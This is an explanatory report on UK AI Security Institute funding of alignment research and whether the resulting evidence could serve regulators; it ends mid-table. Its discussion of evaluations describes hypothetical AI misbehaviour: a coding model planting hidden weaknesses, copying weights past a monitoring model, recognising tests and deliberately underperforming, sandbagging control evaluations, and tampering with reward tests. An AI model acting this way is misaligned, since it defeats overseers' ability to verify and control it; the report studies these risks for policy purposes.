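# Government funding of AI alignment research and the evidence it produces for regulators

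## Alignment evidence, capability evaluations and demand signals

An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check. Researchers also use "alignment" for the work of building such systems. Since 2024 several government bodies, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have paid outside researchers to do that work and to look for ways of checking whether it has succeeded. One question is whether this funding gives AI companies and researchers reason to expect that a public authority will some day want proof of alignment. Another is whether the research yields evidence that such an authority could rely on, or mainly measures how capable the models have become.

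Officials define alignment loosely. The UK government's July 2025 press release for UK AISI's grant fund, the Alignment Project, describes the aim both as making AI "behave as designed" and as making sure that it "always acts in our interests" (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). A system can do the first without the second. For example, a shopping assistant built to push the most expensive product behaves as designed when it does so, but leaves its customers worse off. The definition above covers only what the developer intends, which the developer can write down and a tester can compare with the system's behaviour. It does not settle what should happen when developer and user want different things.

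How AI systems behave when nobody is checking matters because people already give them more work than they can read through. In *Our Research Agenda*, the UK AI Security Institute writes that no known method reliably prevents a sufficiently capable system from getting round its safeguards and causing harm, and that it expects human oversight to become less dependable as capability grows.

### Capability, behaviour and verification

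Suppose a company uses an AI model to maintain its software. The model reads bug reports, edits the code and submits about 10,000 changes a year, and human engineers review a fraction of them. The company fears that the model will slip a hidden weakness into the code that lets an intruder in later.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, testers can copy a codebase, tell the model to plant a weakness and get it past the reviewers, and count how often it succeeds. The AI Security Institute plans a nearly identical test for the codebases of the leading AI developers. It has already built a related test, in which a model must copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a system while completing a legitimate task, without a second AI model noticing. That test is one of a set of 50 that assess whether a system could replicate itself across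 the internet.

If the company's model fails such a test, the company has some reason to worry less, because a model that cannot plant a weakness will not plant one. How much less depends on the testers' effort, since models often perform below their full ability until someone works out how to draw it out. If the model succeeds, the company has reason to worry, but it still doesn't know whether the model would plant a weakness unprompted, just as it can't tell whether its human engineers would do so from the fact that most of them could.

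A behavioural evaluation tests what the model tends to do when it has the choice. The testers set ordinary maintenance tasks, perhaps with a deadline that the model can meet only by switching off a security check, and count how often it does so without any instruction to sabotage. UK AISI calls these "propensity evaluations". In a simple version from its work on crime, researchers put reworded requests for criminal help to a range of models and had another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies would suggest a high propensity to comply. The researchers concede that the test covers only text and a single request at a time, which is quite different from an agent working alone in a codebase for a week.

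Verification means establishing, to a stated level of confidence, that a claim about a model's alignment is true. Suppose a company claims that "this model does not plant weaknesses in our code", and testers find no sabotage in 1,000 maintenance tasks. If the true rate of sabotage were *p* per task, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. At 10,000 changes a year, that still allows up to 30 planted weaknesses. Lowering the bound to one a year would take about 30,000 clean runs.

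Even that calculation rests on a more doubtful assumption, that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. UK AISI's researchers describe several ways this assumption could fail. A model might misbehave so rarely that a small sample misses it, or only once it has evidence that the date is later than any pre-release test. It might also detect the evaluation and deliberately underperform. The ability to tell a test from real use, known as evaluation awareness, can make a capability evaluation unreliable, but it is a more serious problem for a behavioural one. An aligned model and a misaligned model that recognises the test will both pass, and running the test another 30,000 times will not distinguish them.

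The British government has recently begun to use the word "verification" in a looser sense. In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), "AI verification" means checking that claims about how firms have developed, tested and assessed their systems stand up to scrutiny. Such checks are useful, but confirming that a firm ran a thousand tests would not verify its claim about the model if those tests could not have caught the behaviour in question.

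### The UK AI Security Institute and its powers

The British government set up the institute in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to succeed its Frontier AI Taskforce. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that when he arrived in April 2024, most of its technical work was evaluation, which meant testing for worrying capabilities and testing safeguards. He also wrote that every existing technical approach to safety still had important milestones to reach before anyone could confidently rely on it.

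On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which continued to research alignment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. But the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, added a team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's founding document had listed biased outputs among its evaluation priorities.

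The institute began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the government announced that it would divide that department's functions among other departments and move responsibility for the institute to the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). The institute is therefore part of government and close to ministers, not an independent agency.

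The AI Security Institute has no power to block the release of a model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Another minister told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute's role was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

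In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, with no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

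Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange in the House of Lords in which a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that the company had released a model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both before launch. The peer's account does not establish that the release was unsafe, since Anthropic may have fixed the flaws after hearing of them, but either way AnthropicLmade the decision to release.

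According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, still under voluntary agreements. That day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he had no power to enforce this.

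In October 2026, the government tabled a clause on AI for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that may alter part of this, though commentators disagree about how much. Miller's *Cyber security* interprets the clause as a power to gather information after an incident, while Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) interprets it as a broad power to inspect developers and make them test their models. Both describe powers for the government rather than the institute.

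The institute can still influence ministers by advising them. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that after officials at the institute wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, he promised to press for major safeguards before the G20 summit of November 2027.

### What a grant signals

A demand signal is an action by a likely buyer or regulator that shows researchers and firms that a particular kind of evidence will be wanted. *Assuring growth* (2024), a report from the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, projects a world market of $276 billion by 2030 for what it calls AI assurance technologies, which include alignment, auditing and risk management. It also finds that most of these technologies still need research money before they can operate at scale, and that uncertainty about regulation, technical priorities and demand leaves the market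 open. The projection deserves little weight because it depends on the demand that the report calls uncertain. The finding about uncertainty is more useful because it explains why demand signals might matter. A firm will hesitate to spend years on a verification method if it cannot tell whether anyone will require one.

Governments can reduce that uncertainty with two kinds of funding. Push funding pays for research regardless of the result. For example, a university team might get a grant to look for ways to detect sabotage by coding models, and it would keep the money even if the idea failed. Pull funding pays only for a result that meets a stated requirement. A government might offer a prize, or promise to buy the first detection method that catches 99% of planted weaknesses. A legal duty has a similar effect to pull funding without public spending. If hospitals could not use a coding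 model until someone had verified its conduct, suppliers would pay for the verification themselves.

Research grants are push funding, but there is a fair case for treating them as an early signal. By setting up a grant programme, a government officially recognises a problem. The UK government called alignment one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time, and said that solving it would remove one of the largest barriers to adopting AI. A programme also draws in researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else, and a regulator who later wants evidence will need them. Pull funding may also be premature. A prize for a verifiably aligned coding model would need a judge who could tell whether an entry had won, and nobody yet knows how to tell. A government that planned to require proof eventually would plausibly start by funding the science.

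A government with no such intention might fund the same research, since nobody has to use what a grant produces. Ministers also fund research to support universities, attract companies and gain standing abroad, and the press release for the Alignment Project mentions Britain's competitive edge as well as safety. The funder is also the wrong body to make the promise, because UK AISI can pay for a verification method but cannot require anyone to apply it. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee of MPs wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, to hold that power. Because that regulator does not exist yet, research teams with grants today cannot know what it will accept.

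The government's plans of October 2026 have the same weakness. Ministers promised details of support for AI verification "in the coming months", which signals more demand than saying nothing. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement as a whole contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A grant becomes a strong demand signal when it is backed by measures like these.

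### When a regulator could use the evidence

Demand is only half of the matter, because a regulator could want proof of alignment and receive nothing fit to decide on. The yardstick below comes from no statute. It is a working test of whether a regulator could defend a decision that rested on a given piece of evidence. Evidence is usable if it

1. makes a claim about the system being decided on;
2. has a known error rate;
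3. can be reproduced by an outsider with realistic access;
4. holds even if the model behaves differently when tested;
5. comes with a threshold for pass or fail.

Requiring a claim about the system in hand excludes much respectable science. A theorem about an idealised training process, or an experiment on a small model, may be correct and important without showing whether the company's own coding model is safe to keep. Applying the general result to that model requires separate evidence.

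A test of whether a model would plant weaknesses can wrongly pass a model that would or fail one that would not. Testers can learn how often each error occurs only by trying the test on models whose true tendencies they already know. The AI Security Institute admits that the evaluation field has immature tools and haphazard analysis, including in how researchers quantify uncertainty.

Whether outsiders can reproduce an evaluation depends on access as much as method. If a test requires a company's unreleased weights and training records, outsiders can reproduce it only while the company agrees to share them. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. In 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade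 Committee still listed the lack of independent verification, and of any statutory right of access to models, among the ten gaps it identified.

Robustness to evaluation awareness is the hardest condition to meet because, as the coding example shows, an aligned model and a well-disguised misaligned one would both behave well under test. This condition also most clearly separates evidence about alignment from evidence about capability. Although a model can hide an ability, it cannot fake one, so testers who see a model break into a simulated network know that it can. A capability evaluation might therefore meet all five conditions, and justify a regulator in restricting a model, without showing what the model tends to do.

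Researchers cannot discover the threshold, because it depends on how much risk other people should bear. They can report that a model sabotages fewer than three tasks in a thousand, but someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable in a payroll system or a power station. At present the companies decide. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the MPs heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee wants ministers who answer to Parliament to make that decision instead.

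## Funding records of the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has run three grant schemes since 2024: the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. Only the Alignment Project was designed specifically for alignment.

The institute announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The aim, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, was to make society more resilient as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids come to depend on AI. The institute chose 20 projects, the first to receive its grants. Researchers on a project of this kind might study how errors spread when many banks rely on the same model. A financial regulator would want the results, but they would not establish whether the model is aligned.

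The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025. The UK government presented it as part of a £5 million programme on threats to national security, such as the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems. Each project could receive between £50,000 and £200,000, so £5 million would fund between 25 and 100 grants. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply, and the AI Security Institute wanted research that would not happen without its money. The institute also told applicants that their results could inform its tests of real models and its technical advice on policy.

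The Alignment Project followed on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million in funding and grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute led the project with funding from a coalition. The UK government named these backers at the launch: the Canadian AI Safety Institute; CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation; UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), both British public research funders; the companies Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic; and the private funders Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Private investors offered venture capital to companies with commercial ideas.

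Venture capital was the only part of the scheme that depended on future customers. An investor in a company that sells checks on AI models is betting that somebody will pay for the checks, so several such investments would be good evidence of expected demand. The government described the fund again in February 2026, listing grants, computing and mentorship but reporting no investments. The fund's website still offered venture capital in August 2026.

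### The institute's budget

Until 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the department's £58.5 billion research budget includes £240 million (about 0.4%) for the institute over the four financial years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets £1.2 billion from the same budget, five times as much. The institute had grown to over 100 technical staff.

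By February 2026 the Alignment Project had reached £27 million, equal to 45% of the institute's average annual budget under its four-year settlement. This comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because other organisations supplied part of the money and the institute announced the awards before the settlement began. The fund was still a major undertaking for a body of this size, though it was a very small part of British science spending.

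The accounts also suggest what the department wanted from the institute. The £240 million is meant to help government understand the risks of advanced AI, a purpose that both capability evaluations and alignment research can serve. The permanent secretary, Emran Mian, listed more than 30 models tested, a report on trends in frontier AI, access agreements with the major developers, and Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, in his review of the institute's year, but he did not mention the alignment grants.

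DSIT places the institute's work under an aim called "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that aim is the percentage of adults who report encountering potentially harmful content or behaviour online. None of the department's ten principal risks concerns misaligned AI systems. This omission is weak evidence of its priorities, because departments care about many things that they leave off such lists. But if DSIT expected to require proof of alignment, it would have some reason to track progress towards that proof, and none of its published indicators did so.

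### Selecting the first 60 projects

Applicants to the Alignment Project first sent in a short expression of interest, due by 10 September 2025. The AI Security Institute gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", a member of staff who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the proposal and its budget. A separate panel then reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The institute kept sponsors off the final panel in case they argued for proposals they had helped to write, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), its document for applicants.

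Proposals had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capacity. When one applicant asked how the fund would make its results practical for regulators and developers, the institute pointed to actionability, by which it meant clear, tangible outputs relevant to real-world needs. It did not name a regulator that would use the results or describe what evidence a regulator would accept. A team could meet the criterion with useful software that no public authority had asked for.

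The AI Security Institute reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications to the fund from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to DSIT's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the awards on 20 February 2026, the recipients are in eight countries.

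At most 7.5% of applications won a grant. The institute shortlisted about one in eight and funded about three in five of those. The figures show that many researchers will work on alignment if they are paid to, but not how many applicants were new to the field or how many expected a public authority to use the results.

### How much money, and whose

The UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, gave 19 November 2025 as the deadline for notifying applicants of the result. On 27 November, Irving (2025), the institute's chief scientist, appealed for more funders on the social network Bluesky. He wrote that he and the alignment team had found about 100 very promising applications, which left a funding gap of £13–17 million. The figure originated in this fundraising appeal and reflects what the institute's own staff wanted to fund.

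The government announced the awards about three months later than planned, along with £12 million in additional funding. New backers included OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The £12 million was just below the low end of Irving's range for the funding gap.

Dividing £27 million by 60 projects gives a mean grant of £450,000, but Irving's figures imply a smaller one. If the fund held £15 million in November and needed another £13–17 million, about 100 projects would have cost £28–32 million, or roughly £300,000 each. At that price, £27 million would have paid for around 90 projects. Budgets may have grown while applicants worked with their sponsors, or the selection board may have turned down proposals that Irving's team liked. The £27 million may also include the AWS credits, in which case the cash would be nearer £22 million and the mean grant about £370,000.

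In February 2026 the DSIT press release described £27 million as "available" for alignment research. By August the AI Security Institute reported on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that the first round "awarded" over £27 million to over 60 projects. These statements could both be true if the institute had not yet spent all the money in February and made further awards before August. Former members of the alignment team later called it a £30 million fund, which may be a rounded figure or include later contributions. It is safest to say that the fund raised at least £27 million and that the institute says it has awarded all of it.

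It is also unclear how much of this was government money. The press releases of July 2025 and February 2026 do not break down the total by funder. The only cash contribution with a stated amount is £5.6 million from OpenAI, so public money can account for at most £21.4 million, or 79%. If the total includes the AWS credits, the maximum falls to £16.4 million, or 61%. The real proportion is probably lower, because Microsoft, Anthropic and several private funders also backed the scheme, though some may have given computing or advice instead of cash. Some of the public money may also have come from Canada and Australia, which would further reduce the British share.

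When a government funds a programme alone, the sum is a rough measure of how much it wants the result. The £27 million came from governments, companies and philanthropists, some of whom have no role in regulation, so it reflects their combined demand rather than any one government's.

### Company money and independence

In February 2026, OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million, which it valued at about £5.6 million. This was 21% of the fund's £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million added since its launch. It would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects at the mean grant size.

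A grantee who studies ways to verify alignment may find problems with OpenAI's models. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support. The timing lends this some support. OpenAI is unlikely to have shaped the call for applications, which closed five months before the company announced its grant, and Irving's team had picked out its promising candidates by November. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant.

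The fund's rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI's statement suggests. In August 2025, the AI Security Institute told applicants that certain funders might apply their own additional scoring, and that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the type of project. OpenAI may have neither applied its own scoring nor restricted publication, but its statement covers only the selection of projects. A regulator who relied on one of these projects would also want to know who had paid for it and whether the researchers could have published an unwelcome result without permission.

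Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that Zico Kolter, a member of the fund's advisory board, also sits on OpenAI's board. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first 60 grants. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, but has not described them as choosing the winners. Its assessment rules required reviewers to take conflicts of interest into account. Alignment is a small field, and a board without any such ties would probably have lacked expertise. Because of these ties, however, a regulator could not treat the fund's approval of a project as a wholly independent judgement of its quality.

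A subtler influence is who does which research. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not fit a company's plans. This division of labour is sensible for producing more ideas but works less well for verification, because each developer would produce most of the evidence about its own models.

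In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that when he left Google DeepMind for the institute, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take". He writes that some work does run most smoothly inside a company, but that company safety teams tend to choose from a narrow set of strategies, and independent groups might find the ones that work. His argument supports funding independent groups, but it doesn't settle whether the companies should supply the funds.

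Without OpenAI's contribution, the institute would have had to fund fewer projects or find another donor. Refusing company grants would also not have made it independent of those companies, because it relies on them for voluntary access to their models.

### The second round and the alignment team

When the AI Security Institute announced the first awards, it promised that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026, but they did not. By August the institute had posted a notice on the fund's website saying that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason in the notice, but it still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

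The change came at an awkward time for some researchers. The institute had advised that projects it funded directly should last 4 to 6 months, and that other projects in the scheme should last 6 to 24 months. A directly funded team that started in March 2026 and followed this advice would have finished by about September, around when it might have hoped to apply again. The institute had also told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds. The 41 teams that had been shortlisted but not funded were among those with reason to do so.

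The government was breaking up DSIT in the same period. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that peers asked what would happen to the work in the meantime. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier AI models, and wanted an assurance that the institute would keep its momentum. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, said the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and that AI now had a dedicated minister attending cabinet. The reorganisation might have delayed a second round, but neither the peers nor the institute said that it had.

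Irving left the institute in 2026. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research. He calls the institute his favourite job to date, says he will keep advising it, and encourages experienced researchers to apply for his post. Nothing in his account connects his departure with the second round.

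The founding team of Resolution, a non-profit first called Sequent, includes Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team, and more researchers from that team have joined since. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to look for stronger reasons to trust an AI system than tests alone can provide. It chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that it could say so loudly if it found only obstacles.

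Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder that will be its only funder at first. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift, the whole grant is worth about £120 million, which is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project and half of what the institute will receive over four years. The base grant alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project.

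Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took more than five months from its application deadline to make its awards. The comparison is a little unfair, since the institute had to choose among 800 applications and Coefficient Giving considered a single organisation run by well-known people. But it shows how quickly private money can now reach alignment research.

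In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed an alignment team on its job board, with a vacancy for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them. It was also inviting interest from potential research directors. No new call for alignment proposals was known as of December 2026.

### Private money and the state's role

One reading of these events is that the signal worked. A government institute declared alignment a serious problem, hundreds of research teams offered to work on it, and companies that had not backed the fund at its launch added money. People who had worked together at the institute then attracted a private grant far larger than the fund they had run. Resolution cites the institute team's experience of working with Timaeus as one reason for joining forces, so public employment did help create something that private money could expand, as governments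 often hope when they fund early research.

The less flattering reading is that the British state took the lead on alignment and then gave it up. The fund did not reopen on schedule, and several of the people who had run it now work for Resolution, whose priorities ministers do not set. Resolution does not replace the fund either, because it has only a small budget for grants to others and does not plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. The Alignment Project had welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject. Resolution also acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people other groups need. The institute, which wants new research directors, could be one of those groups.

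The largest known commitment to the work now comes from a philanthropist, but the evidence does not support saying that the institute "gave up the lead". The institute has £240 million, an alignment team and a stated intention to run more academic grants, and the August notice ruled out only a similar programme in 2026.

How much a regulator loses from this depends on the kind of research. Irving writes that the institute's work is sometimes good because it happens inside government, and sometimes simply because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A mathematical result about training holds whether it was produced in London or Berkeley, and Resolution intends to publish openly by default, after checking for possible misuse. Work that relies on the government's relationship with AI companies is harder to move. The institute has priority access to leading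 models. Resolution expects that it may need to invest heavily in security before a company will share its most advanced models, and that the company may not always be free to decide whether to share them. Regulators would need that access to check a claim about a particular unreleased model.

The size of the public effort has also drawn criticism. DIGIT, a technology news outlet, called £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development, and questioned how seriously the companies and the British government were taking the fund. Resolution's budget is a better comparison than total AI spending because it pays for the same kind of work, and employing theorists costs much less than building data centres. If one organisation with a few dozen researchers needs £120 million, £27 million spread over 60 teams seems more suited to finding promising ideas than to completing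 work on any of them.

The fund was a weaker demand signal by the end of 2026 than it had been in February, because the promise of a second round had lasted only about six months. Private money does not fix this, because Coefficient Giving cannot require an AI developer to use what Resolution discovers. Coefficient Giving's conditions on the last $52 million concern staff and computing, and the Alignment Project's conditions concern milestones, reports and finishing the work, so both provide push funding.

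## What the calls for proposals asked for and which projects won

The Alignment Project's call for proposals is the closest thing the fund has to a specification. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered to fund "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned systems". Mitigations reduce risk, so the institute was mainly asking for ways to make systems safer, and less for ways to measure or prove how safe they are. A few months earlier, it had set a broader brief for the Challenge Fund, asking for evaluations as well as tools and mitigations.

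Researchers can reduce a risk without finding out how much of it remains. A better training method might make a coding model much less likely to plant weaknesses in its code, but a regulator could not approve the model on that basis without knowing how many it still planted.

### The two research questions

The institute asked applicants how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when the systems attempt them. It also asked how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. When The Alignment Project posted its agenda on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, it labelled the first question "AI control" and the second "AI alignment".

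For the company with the coding model, control research might produce a second AI model that reads every change and blocks suspicious ones, while alignment research might produce a training method that leaves the coding model with no tendency to plant weaknesses.

Evidence about control is easier for a regulator to use because it depends less on what the model would do unprompted. Testers can tell the coding model to plant 1,000 weaknesses and count how many get past the second model. If 10 do, the miss rate is about 1%, and a regulator could see the attacks and count them too. But a misaligned model might deliberately make clumsy attempts so that the safeguard looks better than it is, and testers would have to repeat the exercise whenever a more capable model came out.

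However, a control test does not show that the model is aligned, because a company could keep even a thoroughly misaligned model in check with good monitoring. The fund could therefore answer its first question in full without producing any evidence of alignment.

Both questions are also about collective security, which is narrower than alignment. The shopping assistant that works against its customers doesn't threaten collective security, so a consumer regulator might get little from research that kept strictly to the two questions. But the AI Security Institute told applicants that they could work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and that it would consider topics outside its list.

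### The research agenda

The institute organised its priorities by academic discipline, so that mathematicians or economists could go straight to the questions in their own field. The order runs roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the institute also chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. That is a sensible way to spend a small fund, but it means the list does not rank what a regulator would need first. The amount of detail on each area does not show its importance either, since the Alignment Project attributes the many questions on scalable oversight and debate to previous work by its own teams and their collaborators.

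Information theory and cryptography, which include the mathematics of what one party can hide from another, are at the theoretical end. Research in these fields might prove that a certain inspection would reveal any hidden weakness of a given type, or that no practical inspection could. Even the second result would help a regulator, who could then stop accepting such inspections as evidence. Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem takes. Some answers, such as a completed sudoku, are much easier to check than to find. Work in this area might give a regulator a way to confirm the work of a much stronger system using a weak but trusted checker, and debate is one candidate method.

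Learning theory studies when a model's behaviour on one set of examples will carry over to others. The calculation that 1,000 clean tests put the coding model's sabotage rate below 0.3% assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. A result in learning theory could show how fast that bound weakens as the real tasks differ more from the test tasks. Economists and game theorists study parties with different interests and private information. They might find rules under which a model gains nothing by concealing a fault, although a regulator would still need to know that the model responds to incentives as the theory assumes.

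Cognitive scientists could supply error rates for the company's engineers, who review some of the model's changes. A regulator would want to know how often they approve a dangerous change that comes with a persuasive explanation. Researchers can measure this by planting faults and asking volunteers to find them.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some results, and a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. From research on this, regulators might learn which reward schemes to look for in a company's training records. Post-training is the later stage at which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions. If a post-training method had a well-established effect, a regulator could inspect how the company trained the model as well as the model itself, but would still need some evidence that the method had worked on that model.

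Benchmark design comes closest to producing something a regulator could use directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so outsiders can run it if they have access to the model. But developers can train on a published benchmark, deliberately or by accident, which makes a high score weaker evidence.

The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, lists further priorities of the fund that its own project will address. One is access to a model's internal mechanisms. If researchers could tell from a model's internal activity that it was planning to deceive them, a regulator would have evidence the model could not fake just by behaving well. Another is the safety of AI systems that do AI research. Progress on this would give a regulator some assurance that the AI systems helping to produce alignment evidence had not corrupted it.

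The fund's advisers describe its goal in different ways. On the fund's website, UK AISI quotes two of them, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, who both refer to the project's search for "provable guarantees of alignment". Zico Kolter, another adviser, writes that it will take a lot of research just to make the objectives concrete. Both views can be right, but a guarantee is then some way off, because nobody can prove that a system meets a goal until the goal is precisely defined.

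### Regulators in the criteria and grant terms

UK AISI mentions regulatory needs once in its five assessment criteria. Under "actionable", it asks applicants to consider how their research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs", so a project useful only to companies could satisfy this criterion. In *How to apply*, UK AISI also accepts policy recommendations as a tangible output, alongside real-world applications and help with developing safe systems.

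Applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and another 500 for their deliverables and timetable. The institute suggested that they explain why the problem mattered, how they would solve it and what was new about their approach. It did not ask who would rely on the results. The "Relevant Regulatory Authority" field on the application form referred to the charity regulator or research funding agency with which the applicant's own organisation was registered, not to a regulator that might use the research.

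The AI Security Institute accepts research papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as deliverables. It pays teams monthly after they report on their milestones, and reviews a final report to see whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. Neither the guidance nor the institute's answers to applicants set a threshold for safe behaviour, refer to a technical standard that results should meet, or require a protocol that outsiders can repeat. Because each team agrees its own milestones, some may have promised a reproducible test or a measured error rate, but the general rules did not require either.

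Under the Alignment Project's rules, recipients own the intellectual property they create, but the project gets a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. If a team built a good tool for detecting sabotage, the institute could in principle give it to a regulator without paying for it again. The regulator would still need a company's permission, or a legal power, to use the tool on an unreleased model.

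The institute deliberately left the call open. It had no preference between theory and experiment, or between short-term and long-term results, and it welcomed policy studies that fitted its priorities. This was reasonable when nobody knew which approach would work, but it meant applicants could tell less clearly from the call what research the institute wanted.

### Sorting the funded projects

The AI Security Institute publishes a list of all its awardees, but the count below covers only the projects that the institute, CIFAR and the winners' own institutions described in their announcements. The institute described three, which it chose to show the range of the portfolio. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) described four Canadian projects, and Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, gave more detail on two of them. The ELLIS Institute described one, and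 Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* described two more.

TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) gives only the title of an eleventh project, "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust", by the economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak. The count excludes it because the title alone is not enough to classify it.

Each of the other ten goes under the main thing its description promises to deliver:

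- A method for building, training, correcting or governing AI systems counts as making models safer.
- A way to establish that a claim about a model's alignment is true counts as verifying alignment.
- A tool or estimate that shows what models tend to do counts as measuring behaviour, and one that shows what they can do counts as measuring capability.
- A project that promises only a better understanding counts as basic theory.

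| Project and researchers | What they plan to do | Main aim | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Build a system that weighs the reliability of its information and checks its own hypotheses | Making models safer | AI Security Institute |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Design rules and incentives for AI systems in use | Making models safer | AI Security Institute |
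| Precision optimisation (Silverstein, Ganguli) | Make the outcome of training easier to predict and steer | Making models safer | AI Security Institute |
| Game-theoretic guarantees (Jin) | Limit misaligned behaviour when several AI agents work together | Making models safer | Brooks |
| Online fine-tuning (Kong) | Find out whether retraining a model in use reliably corrects it | Making models safer | Brooks |
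| Rare-event risks (Jiang) | Estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect | Measuring behaviour | Brooks |
| Test awareness (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Geiping) | Measure and reduce models' ability to recognise tests | Measuring behaviour | ELLIS Institute |
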